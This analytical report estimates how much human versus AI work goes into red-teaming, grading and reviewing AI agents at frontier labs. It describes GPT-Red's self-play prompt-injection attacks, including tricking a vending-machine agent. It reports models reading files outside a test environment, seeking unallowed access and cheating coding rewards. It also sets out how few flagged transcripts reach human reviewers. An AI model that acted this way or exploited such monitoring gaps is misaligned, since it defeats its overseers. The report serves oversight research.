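By then OpenAI was training models specifically to attack other models. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes how the company used one against its browser agent. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do what the attacker wants. The attack model's much larger successor, GPT-Red, followed in July 2026.

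Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-Red, an attacker, through self-play against a group of defenders. In each round, the system picks an ordinary agent task, a defender to carry it out, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. It earns a reward if the attack works and stays within the rules. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Training then updates both, so each faces a stronger opponent in later rounds.

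In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using one narrow type of attack. Training against many defenders pushed it to search for each one's particular weaknesses. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model.

People had no part in writing individual attacks, so that step is "model only". They designed the environments and decided which parts of a task an attacker could touch. Programs and models rejected attacks that broke those rules, and the researchers reviewed the results to see whether the checks worked. The closest code for the checking step is "model with a human sample check", although the researchers don't give the sample size.

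OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and attempted 271,588 attacks on 13 models, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. OpenAI rebuilt the contest internally and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's post announcing the model, *GPT-Red* (2026).

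That is a large gap in success rates, but it doesn't directly measure how much of the work people do. Suppose a lab has 100 scenarios like these, and people attack all of them while GPT-Red attacks 10. People would break about 13 and GPT-Red about 8, so people would have made 91% of the attacks and 62% of the successful ones, despite their much lower success rate. If the lab had GPT-Red make all the attacks instead, the human share would be zero with the same success rates.

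Now suppose GPT-Red and people both attack all 100 scenarios, and GPT-Red breaks 84 while people break 13. If GPT-Red also breaks all 13 of those, people add nothing. If there is no overlap, people add 13 of the 97 broken scenarios. The published percentages are compatible with either case.

There are also two reasons to be careful with the 13%. First, contestants could switch freely between 13 models and 41 scenarios, and most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, so nobody was assigned to keep attacking GPT-5.1 until an attack succeeded. Second, it is unclear what the figure measures. OpenAI's post refers to the share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues refer to the average attack success rate. Someone who fails nine times and succeeds on the tenth has broken the scenario but has a success rate of 10%. If the 13% is a rate per attack, it understates the share of scenarios that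 people eventually broke.

Practice against the target seems to explain part of GPT-Red's lead. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to produce a single attack without testing it. It improved a lot once it could query the defender, and GPT-Red, which had trained to work that way, did better still. GPT-Red's success also depends on the target, averaging below 4% in the same kind of exercise against GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

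Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. A contest on fixed scenarios doesn't measure that ability, because the organisers have already devised the scenarios. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules).

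GPT-Red can attack real systems as well as simulated ones. It got an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new product worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. People still supplied the description of the machine, a simulation for GPT-Red to practise on and all three goals.

The human attacks from the contest have lost much of their value as a test. GPT-5.6 was graded as resisting all but one, and a person who inspected the exception found a grading error. OpenAI can learn more from human attackers only if they produce new attacks, and it plans to continue human and third-party red-teaming alongside GPT-Red.

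### What people still did in 2026

The human share of red-teaming is clearest in specialist testing. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports its human-run chemical and biological tests separately from the automated ones. The experts' ratings depend on knowing whether a plan would work in a laboratory, which an automated attacker can't easily check.

Anthropic also pays crowdworkers for adversarial testing and brings in outsiders to attack its safeguards. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The card's summary attributes the discovery only to "a partner", which could mean a person or the partner's software, so the discovery has to be coded as "not stated".

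Anthropic reported internal and external red-teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which was released in June 2026. The company also ran a bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they find. The bounty reportedly logged more than 1,000 hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Those hours add a lot to the human share of effort but nothing to the human share of problems found. The failed search is still useful evidence about the safeguards.

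Bounties have since grown. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November, describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agents set up as companies deploy them. Reflection and other frontier labs are jointly paying for it. Gray Swan organises the bounty. It also ran the contest behind the GPT-Red comparison and repeated that contest five times between early 2026 and August. Gray Swan also sells an automated attacker, Shade, so even a company with a good automated product sees a use for people.

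There is much less evidence on Google and Meta. Meta helped design the original contest, and Reflection names Google DeepMind as a partner in the series, so both companies use some human attackers. We cannot tell from this how much automated red-teaming they do. The estimates below are based mainly on Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Attacks in 2025 and 2026 | Code | Count used below |
|---|---|---|
| Expert chemical and biological tests, Anthropic | People only | None |
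| Crowdworkers' adversarial testing, Anthropic | Not stated | None |
| Bug bounty on Fable 5 | Not stated | 1,000 hours |
| Public prompt-injection contest | People only, or person helped by model | 271,588 attempts on 13 models |
| Shade on coding agents, Anthropic | Model only | 8,000 attacks |
| GPT-Red, OpenAI | Model only | None |

The human share of the work in both the contest and the bounty is uncertain because participants can ask a chatbot for ideas in another window, and the organiser may never know.

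### The human share by attempts, hours and kinds of problem

The contest works out at about 20,900 human attempts per model. That can stand in for the human attacks on one frontier model, because labs helped to design the contest and received the attacks on their own models. If H is the number of human attempts and M the number of automated ones, the human share is H / (H + M). Only the first value of M in this table comes from a document:

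| Automated attacks on one model | Human share of attempts |
|---|---|
| 8,000 (one test with Shade) | 72% |
| 100,000 (guess for all automated tests) | 17% |
| 1 million (low guess, including training) | 2% |
| 10 million (high guess, including training) | 0.2% |

Without the contest, a lab whose own testers write 2,000 attacks while models write 100,000 has a human share of 2%. The human share of attacks used in tests therefore ranges from 2% to 72% in late 2026. If attacks used in training are included, the share is below 2%, but that estimate depends on a guess about the size of training runs.

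Estimating the human share of hours takes even more guesswork. Anthropic's 2022 campaign took up to 3,900 hours and the Fable 5 bounty more than 1,000, so 1,000 to 5,000 human hours per model seems plausible. If an automated attack takes one to five minutes, the 8,000 Shade attacks took between 133 and 667 hours, and people would account for 60% to 97% of the hours spent on tests. A million training attacks would add at least 16,700 hours and reduce the human share to between 1% and 23%.

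To estimate the human share of the kinds of problem found, an estimator would ideally have a log of who found each kind. Suppose people find 40 kinds and models find 50, with 20 found by both. People then found 57% of the 70 kinds discovered, and 29% would have been missed without them. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many kinds everyone missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping by multiplying the two catches and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 40 × 50 / 20 = 100 kinds, including 30 that neither people nor models found. The true number is probably higher, because people and models both tend to find the easy ones.

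Without such a log, we can only guess that the human share in 2026 is between 20% and 80%. The low end is a little above the contest result. If people broke 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red broke 84%, people broke between 13% and 15% of the scenarios that either broke, depending on how many both broke. The high end assumes that specialists and people trying out new features still find most new kinds of problem, as with GPT-4o's voice.

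| Period | Attempts | Hours | Kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90–100% | 95–100% | 90–100% |
| 2024 | 20–80% | 90–99% | 80–95% |
| Late 2026, tests only | 2–72% | 60–97% | 20–80% |
| Late 2026, including training attacks | Below 2% | 1–23% | 20–80% |

Every range in the table is partly a guess. The 2022 row is the best supported, because Anthropic's campaign was entirely human and OpenAI describes its earliest efforts as primarily manual. The 2024 row is the least well supported. Its figures for attempts are based on the assumption that labs expanded some human prompts several times over, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 3. Its figures for kinds of problem are based on OpenAI's view at the time that successful automated attacks lacked variety.

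For tests alone, the ranges for attempts in 2024 and 2026 overlap too much to show that the human share fell. The evidence of change is stronger in training, where Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's predecessors on every production model from GPT-5.2 onwards. Counting the attacks in one of those training runs would narrow the estimate more than counting experts again.

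## Estimating the human share of grading

In 2022, paid workers graded most of the answers that models gave in attacks and tests. By late 2026, models gave nearly all the first-round grades in the largest tests. People still wrote most of the test scenarios and read a small sample of the results.

Grading in training and grading in tests need separate estimates. Unlike a grade in training, a grade in a test doesn't change the model and only informs people. Training also involves far more grades, so a combined figure would be almost useless for estimating the human share in tests.

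### Human and AI feedback, 2022 to 2024

The usual baseline for human feedback is InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine of the model's answers, so the human share of the preference data was 100%.

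The rankings trained a reward model, which then scored about 256,000 new answers during reinforcement learning. The contractors had ranked 4 to 9 answers for each of 33,207 prompts, or between 133,000 and 299,000 answers in total. Even in this project, which made human feedback famous, the contractors therefore judged between 34% and 54% of all the answers.

Meta collected much more human feedback for Llama 2 than OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, in each of which an annotator chose the better of two answers. Each comparison was a separate choice, so Meta's annotators made about 43 times as many judgements as OpenAI's contractors, who made 33,000 rankings. The datasets are closer in number of comparisons, because ranking nine answers settles 36 pairs, and 33,000 such rankings would contain about 1.2 million. If each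 of Meta's comparisons took three minutes, which is a guess, the work took about 71,000 hours, or about 35 years full-time for one person.

Anthropic had already replaced part of this work with a model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used none for harmlessness. To judge harmlessness, a model compared two replies using one of 16 written principles each time. The label was the probability the model assigned to each reply being the better one, for example 80% for one and 20% for the other.

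The final dataset had 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 model comparisons for harmlessness. The human share was therefore 43% overall, 100% for helpfulness and 0% for harmlessness. People wrote 42,496 (23%) of the harmlessness prompts, and a model wrote the rest. The only human contribution to the harmlessness judgements themselves was the 16 sentences of principles that governed them.

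OpenAI used a similar division of labour for GPT-4 in 2023. Its staff wrote multiple-choice rubrics, for example to separate a proper refusal from an evasive one. GPT-4 classifiers applied the rubrics during training, and their verdicts added to the score from the human-trained reward model. In December 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues went further in *Deliberative Alignment* by training OpenAI's reasoning models on safety without any human-written answers, using a grader model that could read the company's safety policies.

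### Who supplies the reward now

A training score today can come from a person's choice, a model's judgement, or an ordinary program that checks whether the code runs or the sum is right. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a growing reinforcement learning effort that focuses on the last two, in the form of model-generated rewards and "verifiable rewards".

Anthropic is less specific about Mythos 5.1. Its summary of the training process mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in its constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave, but not who or what gave the scores. Later in the card, Anthropic notes that the grader in a training task may be a language model or a fixed rule. Crowdworkers still select preferred answers, but without a count, the split between human and automated grading has to be recorded as "not stated". The next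 card doesn't help either, because Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in its training section.

Estimating the human share requires guessing how many answers people judge and how many models score. The low guess for people assumes that a lab still collects as many comparisons as Meta did for Llama 2, which covered 2.8 million answers. The high guess starts from the 133 million contractor chats that The Next Web reported at Anthropic. If a tenth of those chats included one choice between two answers, contractors judged about 27 million answers. If models score between 100 million and 1 billion answers over a training run, the human share is somewhere between 0.3% and 21%.

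That range is wide, and it doesn't measure how much people influence the grades. A few human choices can still shape a very large number of scores through a reward model, while a model that grades from a written principle is less closely tied to any particular person's judgement.

Models now also do most of the work of checking whether the rewards were right. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts from Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Anthropic reports that several researchers then reviewed the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

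This is "model with a human sample check", but people may have read a good part of the transcripts that mattered. The tool flagged about 0.2% of episodes because the model had tried to get more access than its environment allowed. If the tool screened 300,000 transcripts, that is about 600 flagged cases. A few researchers could have read all of those in full, but not the other 299,400.

By September, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cheating at every training step. In one large family of coding tasks, Opus 4.8 judged that Mythos 5.1 had cheated and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, the classifier flagged attempts to cheat much more often, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model.

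In the text of the same card, Anthropic credits manual review with noticing that some computer tasks rewarded password guessing, but in the caption of the accompanying chart it credits "online monitoring". Both can be true, since people did the manual review as part of the monitoring. A coder who read only the caption, however, would probably miss the human part and record "model only".

Anthropic had tested those tasks for loopholes before using them, but with older models that couldn't find some of the hacks. It also hadn't rechecked earlier tasks after improving the process. A person had to notice the problem because the automated check was weaker than the model in training.

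### The automated behavioural audit, step by step

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit is the best-documented example of model grading in a test. An investigator model probes the tested model, and a judge model scores the session. The investigator can write text as if the tested model had said it, or rewind the conversation and try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions the tested model works on a real but isolated computer.

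A widely repeated summary of the April card gives about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and 2,300 sessions for Mythos Preview. Both numbers match the card, but Anthropic calls the list "largely-handwritten", so people wrote more than half of the scenarios, but not all. There were twice as many sessions as scenarios because two investigator models each worked through the list.

| Step | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Human share |
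|---|---|---|---|
| Writing scenarios | About 1,150 | About 2,100 | 50–100% |
| Running sessions | 2,300 | About 4,100 | 0% |
| Scoring dimensions listed | 41 | 60 | Not stated |
| Scores (sessions × dimensions) | Up to 94,000 | Up to 246,000 | About 0% |

The number of scores grew about 2.6 times in five months. That growth overstates the work involved, because the judge scores nearly every session on every dimension, even irrelevant ones that human graders would mostly skip. For example, a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios.

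People still could not easily take over the scoring. At half an hour per session, reading 4,100 sessions would take one person about a year of full-time work, and Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with three other models. Half an hour is probably too little for a session with dozens of conversations.

Until April, Anthropic always used a variant of an earlier model as the investigator, to reduce the risk of a model grading its own output favourably. Mythos Preview was so much better at drawing out bad behaviour that the company used it alongside Opus 4.6. Both models also served as judges, so Mythos Preview graded some tests of itself. Anthropic found no sign that it favoured itself, and no measure showed Mythos Preview as significantly worse than an earlier model under one investigator and significantly better under the other. For Mythos 5.1, the judge was again an earlier model, Mythos 5.

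In the last step, people read transcripts. Across its whole alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated "tens of thousands" of test transcripts, and its experts manually reviewed "hundreds". If "hundreds" means 200 to 900 and "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 90,000, people read between 0.2% and 4.5% of the test transcripts. The true share could be lower if some of the reviewed transcripts came from training or staff use rather than tests.

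As a rough estimate, reading 500 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take 167 hours, or 21 working days, which fits Anthropic's mention of "many person-days of expert time". Its experts chose transcripts "by a variety of means". If they mostly chose transcripts the judge had scored worst, their reading would reveal little about what the judge missed.

Anthropic carried out an alignment audit of Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described agents that could do parts of such an audit. One agent found behaviours already reported in the model's system card, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. Within a year, an automated version of the audit had become a standard part of the company's system cards.

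Petri, a public version of the audit, has a similar division of labour. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 ready-made scenarios, and a judge model scores the results against a fixed rubric. When Anthropic wanted to make an earlier version more realistic, people rewrote scenarios by hand and rebuilt the premise of a few. Two auditor models then tested ten other models, and three judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every transcript. Using judges from rival companies reduces the chance that one model's bias decides the result, but it adds no human grades.

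The latest card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, adds detail about another layer of model grading. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator model with tools for examining the tested model's internal activity goes through each audit transcript. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 whether the tested model privately treated the situation as a test and acted on that. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

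Models now run the session, score the behaviour and assess whether it was genuine. People still have to decide what the 43% means for the other results, and cheema thinks Anthropic has given little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

### People write the standard and a model applies it

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, is a clear example of how labs now divide grading between people and models. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. For each of the test's 5,000 conversations, the physicians wrote criteria for what a good reply should include or avoid. There are 48,562 different criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points.

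The model GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. In a hypothetical example, a parent asks about a baby's fever. The physicians give 8 points for advising urgent care, 5 for asking the baby's age and −6 for recommending aspirin. A reply that advises urgent care and recommends aspirin earns 2 of 13 possible points, or 15%.

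The human share is close to 100% for writing the criteria and 0% for applying them, because the grading model gives all the grades. At half a minute per criterion, physicians would need about 400 hours to grade one tested model by hand.

Arora and colleagues also checked how well the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians. They compared its verdicts with those of physicians who judged whether replies met a set of criteria that several other physicians had agreed were important. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on macro F1, where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing gives about 0.5. Physicians also disagreed with one another, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians more than the average physician did in five of the seven areas that the test covers.

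The check covered only the shared criteria. Most of the 48,562 criteria apply to a single conversation, and agreement on those could be higher or lower.

The physicians' criteria can also be reused. Anthropic reported HealthBench results for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, more than a year after the physicians had finished. A lab that runs HealthBench on ten models gets nearly half a million grades from the same criteria, with no further work by physicians.

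OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar check on a grader that looked for factual errors. People independently assessed the claims the grader had picked out and agreed with it on 75% of them. Staff examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. This is some evidence that the grader worked, though the same company built the grader, recruited the checkers and settled the disagreements.

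People may also write less of a standard than it appears, because models help build and repair the tests. The disclosure about "model assistance" that Pistillo and colleagues quoted comes from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company did not consider this a significant risk for that model, but it warned that staff might accept code changes they did not fully understand, and that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it.

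This affects how every other row is coded. If a person writes a rubric and Opus 4.6 fixes the program that feeds transcripts to the grader, the rubric is still human work, but a bug in the program could change more grades than a badly worded rubric would. Such fixes can't be counted from the Opus 4.6 disclosure, so the estimates below exclude them and probably overstate the human share of test-building.

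### Tests with simulated people

Models have also taken the place of people as the subjects of tests. In Anthropic's influence-campaign test, the model runs a political campaign over several simulated weeks on imitation social media. It can create accounts, post and track its results, and the simulated platforms sometimes ban it. In one scenario, its task is to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other, to inflame divisions between groups in one country. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, for 48 campaigns in all, using a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests.

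Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 at the hardest level. Anthropic associates scores in that range with its second tier of manipulation risk, where a model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate strong models from very strong ones. And the second tier depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and whether their changed beliefs last, while Claude simulated all the targets in the test.

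The human share of the campaign's audience was therefore zero, which limited what the company could conclude. More simulated campaigns would not have helped, because testing whether people believe a model's lies requires human participants. Simulated users can be used to test whether a model will lie, provided the model treats them as real.

Anthropic did not need to settle this in July, when it judged from the same test that Claude Opus 5 was well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation. The lack of real people in the simulation became a problem once Mythos 5.1 scored near the top. Three weeks later, Anthropic used a simulation again for Claude Opus 5.5 and placed it between the two earlier models. The company is developing a more realistic test. It can't target real voters with a voter-suppression campaign, but it could at least test whether a model wins the trust of consenting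 volunteers.

Anthropic uses real participants where it considers the stakes high enough. Mowshowitz quotes some results from a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, described in Anthropic's November card. Of 16 participants working on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 thought they could not have completed it within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

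The graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. They were probably human experts, though the quoted passage calls them only "graders". With 16 more participants on a second problem, and a limit of 16 hours each, the exercise took at most about 500 hours of participants' time. It produced a few dozen results at most, so it adds little to a count of grades, but it measured what happened when real people used the model.

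### The human share by period and kind of grading

The ranges below count answers judged in training, first-round grades in tests, and the scenarios and criteria behind those grades. They leave out ordinary programs.

| Period | Training: answers judged | Tests: first-round grades | Tests: scenarios and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15–55% | 50–100% | 90–100% |
| 2023–2024 | 5–50% | 10–90% | 80–100% |
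| 2025 | 1–30% | 1–30% | 60–100% |
| Late 2026 | 0.3–21% | 0.1–10% | 50–95% |

The high end of the 2022 training estimate comes from InstructGPT. The low end assumes that Anthropic's constitutional training scored about a million further answers in reinforcement learning. The training figures for 2023 to 2025 are guesses that fill the gap between 2022 and late 2026.

The 2022 estimate for test grades is based on OpenAI, which asked its contractors which answers they preferred and used some automated scoring for toxicity. The range for 2023 and 2024 is wide because labs were using both people and automated grading. Meta had people compare Llama 2 with its rivals on about 4,000 prompts, while OpenAI graded GPT-4o's tests with models, people or both. By 2025, a single run of a test like HealthBench could produce tens of thousands of model grades.

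In late 2026, the human share of grades in Anthropic's behavioural audit is close to zero. The table's upper limit for all tests is 10% because the company's crowdworkers also do safety evaluation. The human share would reach 10% if they gave only about 27,000 grades in addition to the audit's 246,000, but would be about 0.1% if they gave a few hundred.

The last row is based on Anthropic's documents and includes no grading counts for OpenAI's GPT-6 series or Google's Gemini 4. In 2025, OpenAI was using model graders in its main safety tests and Google was training on rewards from models. This evidence makes a much higher human share at either company unlikely, but it isn't enough to estimate a separate range for each.

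The fall in the human share is clearest for test grades, where the ranges for 2022 and late 2026 are far apart. In training the ranges still overlap, mainly because nobody outside the labs knows how many of the contractors' chats end in a choice that affects the model. A lab could remove most of that uncertainty by publishing how many answers people judged and how many a model scored in each training run.

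## Estimating the human share of reviewing AI agents at work

Anthropic's safety staff read roughly one in every one to two million transcripts from the company's own working agents. The engineers and customers who use agents almost certainly read far more, but little evidence of how much has been published. Estimates of the human share of reviewing therefore range from almost nothing to more than half, depending on whose reading they include.

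### How much work there is to review

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026. If that many agents ran around the clock, they would work about 5 million hours a week. The paper proposes that labs track how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic published it in September, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

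OpenAI measures agent effort in workdays. In November 2026, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. For a researcher with an eight-hour day, that is about 46 hours of agent work. If checking work takes a tenth of the time the agent spent on it, checking all of it would take the researcher 4.6 hours.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate a similar burden, with even non-technical employees needing half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. By August, agents' hours in interactive sessions outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. That looks close to OpenAI's ratio, but it covers the whole company rather than just researchers and excludes background agents. Pistillo and colleagues quote a passage from the same research which says that sessions spend around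 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If the 6-to-1 ratio includes this waiting time, agents were active for about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

Hours don't measure how closely people direct the agents. Anthropic reports this on a six-level scale that the research group Epoch AI set out in June 2026. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), and AL1 and AL2 cover limited contributions. At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of the task under close direction, while people make the decisions and fit the parts together. At AL4, "AI leads", agents complete most of the task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct and approve.

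For example, a model's test scores might drop unexpectedly. At AL3, a researcher could ask an agent to plot the scores, look at the plot, pick a likely cause and ask for an experiment to test it. At AL4, the researcher could ask the agent to find and fix the problem, and return once the agent has finished.

AI led 26% of Anthropic's measured research work in August (level AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was fully autonomous, so at least 64% was at AL3. People review the work at both levels, but at AL4 they can more easily skip the intermediate steps. The increase in AL4 work therefore suggests that people were reading a smaller share of what agents did, but it doesn't show how much smaller. Pistillo and colleagues add that an average can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task.

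### From the monitor to a human reader

Anthropic's monitor flags one or two in every thousand transcripts. Automated filtering and summarising then reduce these to about 50 a week, which people read.

The monitor reduces the amount of material to review by a factor of 500 to 1,000. The steps between the monitor and the human reader reduce it by another factor of 2,000, from about 100,000 flags a week to 50 reviews. Those steps therefore have more influence over what people see than the monitor does.

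There is also less evidence about how well the steps after flagging work. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. If a monitor flagged 90% of bad transcripts and the filters kept half of those, people would see only 45% of the bad transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.

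The human share also counts every review equally, no matter how long after the agent's actions it happens. Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, which is soon enough to learn from a problem but often too late to stop it. OpenAI has described a faster case, in which its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run still continued for another two and a half hours.

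### Apollo's calculation, line by line

Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the number of flags. If 100,000 flags represent two in every thousand transcripts, there are 100,000 / 0.002 = 50 million transcripts. If they represent one in every thousand, there are 100 million.

| Per week | At 2 flags per 1,000 | At 1 flag per 1,000 |
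|---|---|---|
| Flags | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Transcripts | 50 million | 100 million |
| Transcripts that people read | 50 | 50 |
| Human share of flags | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Human share of transcripts | 0.0001% | 0.00005% |

The inputs to this estimate are rough. The flag rate comes from Anthropic's September measurements and the number of human reviews from its August risk report, so the calculation assumes that both describe the same platform in a typical week. Anthropic also gives the number of reviews only as "on the order of" 50. If the real number was anywhere from 20 to 150, people read between 0.00002% and 0.0003% of transcripts, which is a tiny share even at the high end.

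The hours worked by the 30,000 agents provide a check on the number of transcripts. Dividing their 5 million hours a week by 50 to 100 million transcripts gives an average of three to six minutes per transcript, which is plausible if most transcripts record a short exchange or one part of a larger job. At that length, a person who reads one transcript may see only a fragment of what an agent, or a group of agents, was doing.

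Anthropic's retrospective search covered 481 million transcripts, which equals only five to ten weeks of this internal traffic, though the material was different. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company still took until August to find an incident from January.

Reading every flag would be expensive but possible. At ten minutes each, 100,000 flags would require more than 400 full-time reviewers. At the same speed, the 50 transcripts that people read would take one person about eight hours.

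### Why OpenAI's figure isn't comparable

Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 report that OpenAI escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' trajectories for review. This makes OpenAI appear to review a share 10 to 200 times as large as Anthropic's.

However, OpenAI's numerator is trajectories that the company escalated, while Anthropic's is transcripts that people read. If Anthropic's flags counted as escalations, its share would be 0.1% to 0.2%, which would exceed OpenAI's by the same factor of 10 to 200. The estimates are also about five months apart, and OpenAI's covers only coding agents. In addition, one company's trajectory may be much longer than the other's transcript.

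Apollo's headline estimate is that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity at each company. This is a safe upper limit for dedicated safety review, but for Anthropic it is at least 100 times the result of the detailed calculation.

### The people who use the agents

The calculation covers one Anthropic platform and one small group of reviewers. It leaves out employees who read the work of the agents they use. If those employees read 1% of the transcripts, they would read 500,000 to 1 million a week, at least 10,000 times as many as the safety reviewers read.

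Employees do catch misbehaviour this way. The Centre for the Governance of AI notes that OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. The Centre considers this weak evidence that the monitor works, since employees may notice only the obvious cases, but the reports show that some human review happens outside the official chain.

It is harder to establish how much the users read. A non-technical employee at Anthropic would need about 20 hours of a 40-hour week to read everything. If that employee spends 2 to 10 hours reading, the human share is 10% to 50%. Engineers probably read a smaller share, because they tend to run more agents. Agents also hand dozens of tasks to sub-agents, as Wheatley describes, and perhaps nobody opens those transcripts.

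Wilmers and colleagues find that employees have responded with "meta-work", which means building tools to make agents' work visible and monitoring whole pipelines of agents. An employee who watches a dashboard for an hour raises the human share of effort but may not read any transcripts. Users also read for a different purpose than safety reviewers do. Somebody who wants a working sales report will notice a wrong total but may miss that the agent opened files it had no permission to use.

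### Who reads AI-written code before it is merged

Code is the best place to get a more exact estimate, because companies normally review it at a fixed point. An engineer or an agent proposes a change in a pull request, and somebody checks it before merging it into the shared codebase.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 and more than 90% by November, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work rather than typing code themselves. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they can merge.

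Indirect evidence suggests that people still review a good deal. Human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which would be unlikely if most changes went through without review. But this doesn't show how carefully people read the changes, and Anthropic had warned in February that staff might accept changes they did not fully understand.

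The growth in output gives a rough way to estimate the share of code that people still review. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people in 2024 read every change before merging it, spent 10% of their time doing so, and read no faster now, then reading everything would take 80% of their time. If they still spend 10%, they read about 13% of the code. If they spend 50%, they read about 63%.

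All three assumptions are guesses. Some code, such as automatically generated tests, needs less attention than a change to the system that trains the next model, so engineers may read nearly all of the important lines and few of the rest. Claude can also explain a change to the person reviewing it, which may speed up the review but makes it partly automated.

Anthropic ran the automated reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that the company's engineers had missed and that had caused earlier incidents on the Claude website. It would also have missed the other two-thirds, so the result supports adding an automated reviewer more clearly than it supports removing the human one.

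### Customers who approve, interrupt or let the agent run

Anthropic's customers also oversee agents, and the data on their oversight is better. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally required permission before running a command or changing a file. Users could approve each action or set the agent to approve everything automatically.

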